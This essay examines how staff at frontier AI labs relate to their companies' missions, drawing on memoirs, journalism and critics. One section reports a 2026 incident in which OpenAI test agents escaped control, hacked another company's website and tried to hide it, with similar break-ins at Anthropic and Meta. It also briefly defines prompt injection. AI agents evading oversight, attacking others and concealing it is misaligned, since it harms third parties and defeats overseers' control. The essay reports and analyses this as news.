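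The question is a weak test of sincerity because the loss is hypothetical, so applicants can easily say they wouldn't mind the stock going to zero. Some applicants to top AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One candidate wrote on Blind that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. If interviewers mark down that answer, they may be rejecting some of the most honest applicants. The question could still affect who works at the company, because people who find it ridiculous may take a job elsewhere. Successful candidates also learn from it, before their first day, what their colleagues expect them to believe. In the company's early days, a recruiter sent a similar signal by asking Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to good causes.

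After they join, staff hear from Amodei directly. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spent a third of his time, "maybe 40%", making sure the culture was good. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, then takes questions. He covers subjects including Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry, and geopolitics. Staff call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he tried to resist. He also writes at length in a company Slack channel, often in reply to worries raised in staff surveys.

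He told Patel that the point of the talks was to be known for telling the company the truth and to avoid "corpo speak". With 2,500 employees, he could no longer follow every model or product, and the talks let him reach people without passing messages through six layers of management. Anthropic's staff has more than doubled since then, so most of the people who can attend joined after he described the practice.

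Amodei also said he worried that one of the most important decisions of the period would reach him as half a page of notes, with two minutes to choose between A and B before lunch. He was describing how fast everything was happening, but that speed also gives a sincere leader a reason to spend so much time on culture. People who have no time to consult a policy will fall back on what they already believe, including when they make the many smaller decisions that never reach the chief executive.

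Some accounts suggest that Amodei's beliefs override commercial advice. According to The Information, someone at a closed meeting with investors proposed an advertising campaign about AI's promise for drug discovery. Amodei refused because this time the questions were about humanity's survival. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor described him as more of a religious leader than a chief executive, apparently as a complaint, though a believer in the mission could take it as praise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way".

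### Rituals at OpenAI and habits at DeepMind

Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was a more openly religious figure. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that he liked to tell colleagues to "feel the AGI" and led staff in chanting the phrase at the 2022 holiday party. Employees made a Slack emoji of it. At a leadership retreat, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI system with bad goals.

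Sutskever made practical plans in the same spirit. In 2023 he told his team that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments everywhere would want the technology and its makers would need protection. He assured them that using the bunker would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) relays the story from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. A researcher who was there told Hao that a group including Sutskever believed AGI would bring about "a rapture. Literally a rapture." The researcher was plainly describing other people's belief, which suggests that not all of OpenAI's staff shared it. An emoji can also be sincere or a joke, and the engineers Kunda studied were capable of both.

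Sutskever's rituals prepared people emotionally for a single event, whereas Amodei uses his talks to explain the company's strategy and let staff question it. Each practice depends heavily on one man. Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but the board reinstated Altman within a week, and Sutskever left the following year. His conviction was strong enough to make him act against his own company's chief executive, which is hard to explain if it was only a show for colleagues.

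Far less is public about how staff at Google DeepMind learn the mission, and they may need less persuading. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting protein structures with AI, so a new researcher can see results that support the founding story. Google created the lab in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. The merger brought the lab closer to Google's products. In 2019 Hassabis was proud that DeepMind published hundreds of papers a year. By April 2025, the Financial Times reported, researchers had to wait six months before publishing some papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. That rule fits a mission to advance science less well than it would fit a mission to keep dangerous technology in careful hands.

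### Would a mere management tool look any different?

To get long hours and loyalty from people who could easily find jobs elsewhere, a cynical executive might screen applicants for shared values, give frequent talks about the company's place in history, and cultivate a reputation for frankness. She might also ask new hires to write down why they chose the company, because people tend to become more attached to a choice after defending it in writing. Managers at the company Kunda studied relied on speeches and slogans in much the same way. Amodei himself said that his openness makes people "more than the sum of their parts", a benefit any manager would want.

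The practices are therefore poor evidence of whether the mission is only a tool. A leader who believed in the mission would adopt them too, because he would want colleagues who agreed with him and he could not supervise thousands of people in person. Normative control works best when the person exercising it is sincere. The question is what happens when the mission conflicts with the company's interests.

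The most informative cases would be decisions where the mission favoured an option that leaders expected to be expensive and not to bring enough good publicity to compensate. They would be more informative still if a rival in the same position had chosen differently. Another sign would be staff successfully citing the mission against their managers. If the mission is only a managers' tool, an engineer who cites it to delay a launch should fail.

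The best evidence of Anthropic's sincerity may be an early decision. According to *Core views*, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous. Few people were watching Anthropic at the time, so it had little publicity to gain from restraint. But nobody knew how popular chatbots would be, so the sacrifice looks larger now than it could have then. Anthropic began to release Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. That justification is harder to use today. In his November post, Amodei wrote of having "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the mission, which implies that Anthropic had a lead.

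In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models without restrictions. It lost government contracts, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. The comparison is close to ideal because the two companies faced the same customer in the same month. Axios points out that the refusal may not have cost Anthropic money overall, because its Claude app went to the top of the American download charts afterwards. But its leaders could hardly have counted on that when they refused, and a business that cared only about revenue would have been unwise to take that risk. The case is decent evidence that conviction guided at least one major decision by Anthropic's leaders, though we can infer less from it about the thousands of people who had no say in the decision.

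Evidence from the same month supports the other side. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of ability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, citing competition and the lack of regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). If the mission were decoupled from the work, one would expect a lab to drop a promise once keeping it hurt its business. Yet a sincere believer in steering could have made the same choice, reasoning that a careful lab that falls behind can no longer steer. The argument for building can justify keeping a safety promise or breaking it, depending on which keeps careful people at the frontier. This makes the argument very hard to refute from outside, and hard for people inside to notice if it has stopped guiding them.

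Internal records would be more useful than further statements of belief. They could show how often culture interviewers reject candidates whom technical interviewers wanted, and how often a safety objection delays a release that sales staff had already promised to customers. It would also help to know what later happened to the careers of the people who objected.

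## The view that the labs are ordinary fast-growing technology companies

On the second account, the frontier labs are ordinary technology companies that are growing very fast and competing over products, and people work there because the problems are interesting and the job is good for their careers. Most of them spend the week fixing code, running experiments and trying to release something before a competitor does. They may sincerely believe what they say about humanity's future, but an observer could ignore that belief and still predict nearly everything that happens in the office. A sincere mission might explain why Anthropic refused the American military's terms, but few people at a frontier lab ever make a decision like that.

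### A year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen's memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI*, is the most detailed first-hand evidence for this view. He had previously co-founded Segment, which makes software for handling customer data. He joined OpenAI to understand how the models were trained and where they were heading, to learn from very good colleagues, and to launch a great product. He found it hard to imagine building anything with more impact than AGI, but he doesn't list benefiting humanity among his reasons for joining. He was nervous about having a boss again, and kept fairly quiet about the new job in case it didn't suit him. He advises founders whose start-ups are going nowhere to rethink the business or join a big lab.

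OpenAI roughly tripled in size during his year there, and much of what he describes resulted from that growth. Reporting lines, hiring and the process for releasing products all broke down. The team doing a piece of work usually made the technical decisions, so he found about half a dozen separate pieces of code for the same basic jobs. He considered these the normal problems of any company that grows this fast.

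Nearly all communication went through Slack, and he received about ten emails in his time there. When he asked for the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI has since started making them. People began projects without asking permission, and teams formed around the ones that looked promising. The head of the Codex team told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". To get research done on a problem, someone usually had to make a researcher curious about it, and problems that seemed boring or already solved tended to go untouched. If researchers chose their work mainly by its importance to humanity, they would probably work on more of the boring problems.

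OpenAI was also very secretive. It had separate Slack workspaces for people with different permissions and tightly controlled revenue and spending figures. French-Owen attributes this to public scrutiny, including from Twitter users who ran bots to spot new features before launch, and does not mention the danger of the technology. Staff watched Twitter closely, and a viral post about OpenAI would probably reach someone who took it seriously. A friend of his joked that the company "runs on twitter vibes". Even for Codex, a tool for programmers, the team measured success by subscriptions to ChatGPT's Pro plan.

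He compares the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, the laboratory where American scientists built the first atomic bombs, by which he means a group of scientists and tinkerers exploring the edge of their field. In his telling, they accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history, and the company later wanted to sell to businesses and governments too. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), similarly recalls in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that ChatGPT began as a research preview and spread on a scale nobody had predicted. OpenAI was still small when ChatGPT launched, so nearly everyone there now joined a company that already had a hit product.

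Many OpenAI employees came from Meta, another company with hit products. The Information searched LinkedIn about three years after ChatGPT's launch and found roughly 630 of them, about a fifth of the staff by its count, and they had their own Slack channel. Fidji Simo, who had run Facebook before heading OpenAI's applications business, assured staff that she didn't want to repeat her time at Meta, but some were still uneasy. Their unease suggests that they expected OpenAI to be a different kind of company.

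### Seven weeks to build Codex

In November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February its internal prototypes were working well and other companies' AI coding tools were quickly becoming popular, so staff felt pressure to move quickly. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help. A week later, OpenAI merged two teams, somewhat chaotically, and began a sprint, a period of very long hours before a release.

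The team wrote and launched the product in seven weeks. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight on most nights, woke with his newborn at 5:30, and was on his way back to the office at seven. He worked most weekends, while his partner did most of the childcare. When the team needed experienced engineers to meet the launch date, managers on the ChatGPT team lent it two by the next day. The night before the launch, five people stayed up until four in the morning to get the code running, then returned for an eight o'clock livestream.

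The Codex sprint was the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade, and a highlight of his career. He says the team pushed because "every week counted", and that it reminded him of Y Combinator, a training programme for start-ups. He doesn't mention AGI or its dangers in his account of the sprint. He wasn't sure he had ever worked on anything with so much impact, citing the 630,000 public pull requests (proposed changes to code) that Codex produced in its first 53 days. Plenty of engineers have worked like this to launch products that nobody claimed would save or endanger anyone, so long hours at a lab are weak evidence that staff believe in the mission.

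### What French-Owen was in a position to see

French-Owen saw from the inside how OpenAI builds products and could compare it with his own company. He was less well placed to judge how it handles danger. He joined in May 2024, after the board's attempt to remove Altman and most of the internal argument over the team working on how to control superintelligence. That team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month. The Slack permissions must also have hidden some of the company from him.

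This matters most for his claim that safety work at OpenAI focused on practical risks. He wrote that a large number of people did this work, more than readers of OpenAI's critics might guess. The risks included self-harm, hate speech, political manipulation and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model that reads it. Any company with hundreds of millions of users would face problems like these. But he also counted help with biological weapons as a practical risk, which few other companies with consumer apps have to consider. His distinction is closer to present versus future dangers than to small versus large ones. He gave no numbers for staff or spending, and he complained that most of the work goes unpublished, so outsiders can't easily check his impression.

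### How staff at Chinese labs describe their work

Chinese labs build similar models with similar methods, but their staff talk about the work differently. In April and May 2026 Nathan Lambert, who works on training models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, toured most of the leading Chinese labs with a group of Western writers. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that many of the core researchers he met were still students. Kevin Xu, who was on the same trip, writes in Interconnected (2026) that these "interns" stay for a year or two, have full access to data and computing power, and are mostly in their mid-twenties.

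Few of the researchers had developed opinions about the economics of AI or its long-term risks, and Lambert's questions about these seemed to confuse them. They saw their role as building the best model. They often shrugged off business questions too, whereas everyone in the American industry seemed to him obsessed with them. When the visitors asked what AGI was, researchers at different labs said it was when AI "can replace me", and according to Xu they sounded curious rather than worried. One at the start-up Moonshot AI said, half seriously, that AGI was the friends you make along the way. At Z.ai, another company, a screen by the reception desk always shows progress towards AGI as 42%, a joking reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

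Lambert thinks this attitude helps them build good models. A large language model depends on many small improvements to its data, design and training, and these have to work together. The team must sometimes drop a brilliant person's idea because the model is better without it, which is harder if researchers want to become famous for their own contributions. Lambert had heard that American labs sometimes need to pay off a top researcher to stop them complaining that their idea was left out of the final model, though he wasn't sure this was exactly true. He also repeated a rumour that such politics had wrecked Meta's Llama team. He thought students have fewer old assumptions to unlearn and will do unglamorous work. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence about American labs is mostly gossip.

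The modesty may have other causes. Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss society to "extreme humility", but soon corrected himself, writing that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, argues in *Mandate of AI* that the state there decides what AI is for, and that companies and their staff understand that this is not their decision. A researcher is safest predicting his own redundancy when he talks to foreigners who might write down what he says. Xu found that researchers wanted AI to be safe but regarded that as the government's job. Ordinary researchers also had no good way to influence policy, so they had little reason to spend time on it. If Wang and Xu are right, these researchers are a poor guide to how American staff would talk if they lost interest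 in the mission.

Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression and that the visitors met only a few people at each company. An unnamed source told The Beijing News that the tour was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Lambert had been struck by how respectfully the labs spoke of each other. A commenter on Interconnects who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that the rivalry was real, and that people might not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Several of the travellers reported the same modest answers, but they were often in the same rooms, so their accounts are not independent.

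The visitors did find people working on the kind of safety French-Owen called practical. One developer's main difficulty was stopping an AI agent from hacking websites, and technicians had been working on such problems for months before the Chinese regulator issued guidance on agents. Technicians at Moonshot told Lingua Sinica that AI safety research was "overrated" and that they had too little computing power to need to worry about superintelligence.

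### Ambition without a story about danger

Some Chinese executives do talk about AGI, and Brookings cites Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as an example. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that "our destination is AGI". His reasons were the difficulty of the problem, curiosity, and a wish for Chinese companies to contribute to basic research instead of copying it. ChinaTalk points out that the company's mission statement mentioned curiosity but not safety or the stakes for humanity. Liang said his staff were mostly new or recent graduates and PhD students, and "no wizards". Anyone with an idea could use the company's chips without approval. One of its best-known inventions, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs, began as a young researcher's own idea, and a team spent months making it work.

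A record of a later meeting, at which Liang talked for nearly four hours, leaked in July 2026. *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (Royle, 2026) describes it as a session with staff, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says he was addressing investors. If so, he had a reason to make the company sound attractive. He said that DeepSeek sets no performance targets and has never written down its vision, and that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up.

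DeepSeek, as Liang describes it, is organised much like the research side of OpenAI in French-Owen's memoir, although OpenAI's founders worried publicly about the harm AI could do and Liang seems hardly to discuss it. The freedom both companies give researchers therefore probably has more to do with the uncertainty of research than with the story either company tells about itself. But DeepSeek is a bad example of an ordinary technology company. Liang said that at one point in 2025 it considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, although their users were very loyal. A company that cared mainly about product competition would not have neglected them. Liang could afford to neglect them because his hedge fund had paid for the research.

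The Chinese labs show that people can build strong models without a story about the fate of humanity, but the first labs to build them may still have needed one. Liang decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. He recalled that Chinese technology companies had lacked the confidence to attempt frontier research, and said that "innovation starts with believing". DeepMind and OpenAI hired their first researchers when many experts considered human-level AI distant or unrealistic, so a grand story may have been much more useful to them than to anyone copying a proven method.

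### Unusual talk and ordinary decisions

The obvious objection is that staff at ordinary companies don't debate human extinction, and senior staff don't resign over it. Xu, who found no "philosopher kings" at the Chinese labs, noted that many Western researchers worry privately about safety and some lobby lawmakers. French-Owen found OpenAI more serious than outsiders might expect, partly because the stakes felt so high, and the first he named was building AGI. People also leave other technology companies over ethics. About a dozen employees resigned from Google in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Staff who leave a lab because AI might kill everyone have a broader objection, since it concerns the company's main product rather than a single contract like Maven.

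A defender of the ordinary-company view can accept all of this and reply that decisions still follow normal commercial incentives. OpenAI's staff may talk about superintelligence over lunch, but the company released Codex when it did largely because rival coding tools were selling. In December 2025 Altman reportedly declared a "code red" over competition from Google and paused non-core projects, as Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* recounts. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* reported on a possible form of advertising that Altman had once called dystopian. Sociologists would call this gap between what an organisation professes and what it does "decoupling".

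Many decisions fit both accounts. French-Owen gives OpenAI "a ton of credit" for letting anyone use ChatGPT, even without an account, and sees this as proof that it means to share the benefits of AI. A consumer company that wanted as many users as possible would do the same. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 and its refusal of the military's terms in 2026 are harder to explain commercially. Both may have protected its reputation with customers and recruits, but if any benefit to a company's reputation counts as a commercial interest, no decision could be evidence against the view. The view would be testable if it included the prediction that, when a safety concern threatens a launch date, the labs that talk most about extinction delay about as rarely as those that talk about it least.

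## The view that talk of salvation and extinction serves the companies

Several critics of the labs think that talk of salvation and extinction helps the companies raise money, hire people and get a hearing from governments, whatever the people who talk that way believe. It can do this even if it has little effect on how engineers spend their week. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "latent function" for an effect that nobody intends or notices. His best-known example was the Hopi rain ceremony, which doesn't bring rain but may hold the community together, whether or not the dancers sincerely expect rain.

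### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao was one of the first journalists to get inside OpenAI, according to *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'* (Cadwalladr, 2026). When she began covering the company in 2019, she thought its people were "the good guys", in the words of Penguin's page for *Empire of AI*. She spent three days at its office that August. Her profile, which MIT Technology Review published in early 2020, described a company that talked about openness but guarded its work closely.

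Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, including about 90 current or former OpenAI staff and another 40 or so who had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or the data supplier Scale AI. She explained the title in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Decolonizing the Future*. Colonial empires took other people's land and labour and said they were civilising them. Each also claimed to be morally better than its rivals, as the British did of the Dutch and the French did of the British, so it had to grow strong enough to beat them. Hao sees the same reasoning in AI companies that claim they alone can be trusted with AGI. The founding stories of OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern.

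Hao also compares the labs to the British East India Company, which turned trade into political power until it ruled much of India with the Crown's support. But she acknowledges in the book that AI companies don't use the open violence of colonial empires.

Hao's most useful evidence about self-narratives is the history of OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity. In 2015 the promise meant running a non-profit that would share its patents. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In 2019 the company temporarily held back the full version of GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and set up a for-profit arm to pay for computing power. From 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model. By then benefiting humanity meant staying ahead of less trustworthy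 rivals, which required ever larger models, datasets and data centres. Hao accepts that the mission may have begun sincerely, but argues that it was vague enough for OpenAI's leaders to reinterpret whenever their plans changed.

Each step also has an innocent explanation. Publishing instructions for building a dangerous model is a bad idea, and larger models did turn out to work better. But a mission that can justify both openness and secrecy doesn't restrain the people who interpret it.

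Hao also asks whom "humanity" includes. She interviewed Mophat Okinyi, one of the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI through Sama. His team handled sexual content, and his quota was 15,000 pieces a month. The workers read each passage closely enough to record details such as whether it described abuse and whether the abuse involved children. OpenAI had produced some of the passages by prompting AI models to invent horrific scenarios, so that its filter would have more examples to learn from. Okinyi began to lose his sense of self, and his wife left him, taking his stepdaughter with her. Hao recalls that when she reported on the workers for the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI replied that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity.

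Hao told Hendrix that only ideology could explain why OpenAI paid researchers millions and someone like Okinyi about $2 an hour. This overstates the role of ideology, because very few people can train a frontier model, while many can classify text, and wages in Nairobi are low. Sama also supplied content moderators to Facebook, which did not claim to be saving humanity. OpenAI's mission better explains how it defended the arrangement than why the pay was so low.

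OpenAI has said little in its own defence. According to Hao, the company promised for months to cooperate with her book and then didn't. Shortly before publication, Altman wrote on X that he had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about him and OpenAI (Hao's was the third, without his participation), and that some people were "so intent on twisting things". Hao told Big Think that, apart from this post, OpenAI had "not responded at all". Readers therefore don't have the company's account of particular episodes.

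The book contains at least one serious error. Hao had written that a planned Google data centre in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population (WIRED, 2025). A Chilean government document had given the residents' use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, so the comparison was too high by a factor of 1,000. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, helped to uncover the mistake, and Hao (2025) published a correction and thanked him. The mistake badly exaggerated one environmental harm, but it doesn't affect her account of how OpenAI used its mission.

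### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres look further back, to where the ambition to build AGI came from. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. In a 2024 article in First Monday, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism** hopes to enhance people with technology, for example by greatly extending their lives.
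- **Extropianism** and **cosmism** look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space.
- **Singularitarianism** expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Rationalism** here means a community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the list.

The article traces these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements are closely connected to it. According to the summary by Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres think the old discriminatory attitudes survive, for instance in a preoccupation with IQ. They also note that billionaires who sympathise with these movements have put enormous sums into them and into AGI. They acknowledge that many people working on AGI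 don't hold such views, but argue that the ideologies still drive the race to build it.

Gebru and Torres regard utopia and apocalypse as parts of the same outlook, because prominent people who warn that AGI could kill everyone also say the benefits are worth the risk. In their view, calling AGI a safety problem lets a company pose as humanity's protector while it builds unsafe products and gathers power. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, accuses the movement of using the language of safety and benefiting humanity "to evade accountability".

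The article also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined purpose, so engineers can test whether it works. Nobody can write an adequate test for a system that is supposed to do everything. The labs do test their models for many particular dangers, but they can't anticipate every use.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Brennan concedes that the label captures something. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI have blood on their hands, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Shared assumptions don't amount to a shared ideology, however, and Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they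 held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Brennan also argues that the main dispute is factual. People who expect AI to cause human extinction within 30 years will prioritise it over climate change, and people who don't probably won't, whatever they think about the far future.

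The eugenic origins are also weak evidence about what AGI talk does now. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists use every day without sharing his views on breeding. Researchers at Chinese labs build similar models with little interest in this sort of philosophy. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues' study of AI safety forums, careers and prizes supports a narrower claim, which is easier to defend because it concerns whom people in the field learn from today.

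### Criticism that advertises the product

Companies can also benefit from their critics. Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and merely replaces the excitement with alarm. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* discusses the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Facebook's advertising. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Facebook is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that it has built a mind-control ray is repeating the sales pitch. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to fears that AGI will launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

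The term "criti-hype" fits outside commentators better than lab staff, who have often seen what their models can do and don't need to rely on press releases. It also applies only where the claims are inflated. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was good publicity, but it was also accurate. Opponents of the labs can engage in criti-hype too, and Hao's picture of AI companies as world-spanning empires is arguably flattering to them.

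### The warnings of September 2026

The argument resumed after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls for AI development to slow down.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) refused to guess whether the executives meant their talk of extinction. She wrote that such talk is "highly convenient" regardless, because it lets them avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was spreading across party lines and some schools were banning AI.

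Another explanation for the timing is the summer's many alarming incidents, which *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins by their own agents. Futrelle, writing in The Nation, a left-wing magazine critical of technology billionaires, concluded that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

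The British science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he thinks such warnings make the product look impressive, because a technology that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. He also cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says extinction claims may create a smokescreen for present dangers "whether intentionally or not". Ball's own examples of those dangers include fraud, child abuse images and deepfakes.

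He also objects to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the company simply had poor security. Dramatic language can help an employer in a case like this, because a story about rebellious machines leaves out management's negligence. But OpenAI's negligence doesn't make the agents' behaviour less worrying, because nobody had told them to attack another company or hide the evidence.

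In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect, went further, arguing that the industry had set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding. Journalists therefore asked few questions about where Hubinger's number came from. Ball thinks these men now seem to believe the myth themselves. Stewartson (2026) is less charitable and, in *AI could kill all humans!*, calls the warnings "psyops", or psychological warfare. For that to be true, many people would have to lie consistently, including in private. Researchers confided their fears to Jasmine Sun off the record, which is evidence against it.

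### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the claim about distraction. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

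Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently make them care less about present harms. In the second experiment, it lowered their rating of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the effect. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

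The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about more than one danger at a time. But critics such as Lennard are mainly concerned with what politicians and companies do, and a legislature has limited time. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of exposure to the same story.

### Whether the warnings are sincere and whether they help the companies

People who take the warnings seriously often reply that the worry is older than the companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could outgrow human control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Some who voice the worry have also given up well-paid jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced that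 they were leaving for METR, a non-profit that investigates dangerous AI behaviour.

Both replies are about whether the warnings are sincere. The first shows that no marketing department invented the idea, and the second shows that some people believe it strongly enough to give up their jobs and possibly their equity. Neither rules out that the warnings help the companies. A firm can profit from an idea it didn't invent, and a researcher who resigns in protest may convince customers that her former employer's models are remarkably powerful.

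The reply that warnings invite regulation is relevant to whether they help the companies. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria*, a criticism from the right, noted that Coxon wanted governments to regulate AI and slow it down. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September alarm. Investors don't seem to reliably welcome gloom either, since "doomers" had low status among the investors Sun knew.

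Warnings do a company little harm if no rules follow. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) notes that an earlier wave of warnings led to an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and several draft laws, after which public attention moved on. A company can also warn about AI in general while opposing particular laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill lukewarm support, and Musk backed it, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, but at the end of November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two positions are compatible, since a slowdown is not a pause, but he rejected the option that would have hurt Anthropic most.

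To explain the warnings by their benefit to the companies, critics would need to show both that the benefit exists and how it keeps people there making them. Hiring could plausibly do this. A lab that attracts believers gets motivated staff, does well and can hire more believers, without anybody planning to use the belief as advertising. Executives might also adjust the message to the audience, which would look more calculated. Anthropic's share prospectus, which mentions extinction only briefly, suggests some adjustment. But there the company played the danger down to potential investors, which is the opposite of what one would expect if doom were mainly a sales pitch to them.

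## The view that sincere belief drives the race

Some of the harshest critics of the frontier labs are former staff who never doubted their colleagues' good intentions. They agree with the labs' defenders that people there believe in the mission, but they think this belief causes the harm. In their view, someone who only wanted to get rich might stop when the danger became obvious, while someone who thinks the world is safer in their hands has a reason to go faster.

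### The must-lead argument

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate a computer, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still writes that the company selects altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has an "immense care for the world".

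He worries about where that care leads. The reasoning, which might be called the must-lead argument, starts from the belief among a lab's staff that they are more careful than their rivals. If they are right, the world is safer while their lab is ahead, and anything that would lose it the lead is itself a danger. Working fast becomes a duty, and a safety measure that would slow the lab down needs an exceptionally good case. Staff also start to see rivals' safety measures as tactics because, already believing the rivals are careless, they assume the rivals want to improve their image or constrain the lab.

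This goes further than the argument for building in order to steer, which requires a careful lab to be at the frontier but not ahead of the others. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic moved from one position to the other in stages. At first it was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to favour pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Each stage is easy to defend to someone who has accepted the one before.

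He also gives examples of safety policies that yielded to competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause under certain conditions. It also decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps none of a business customer's data, but then reversed the decision. The second example is less damning, because customers have good reasons to want privacy even if stored data would help catch misuse.

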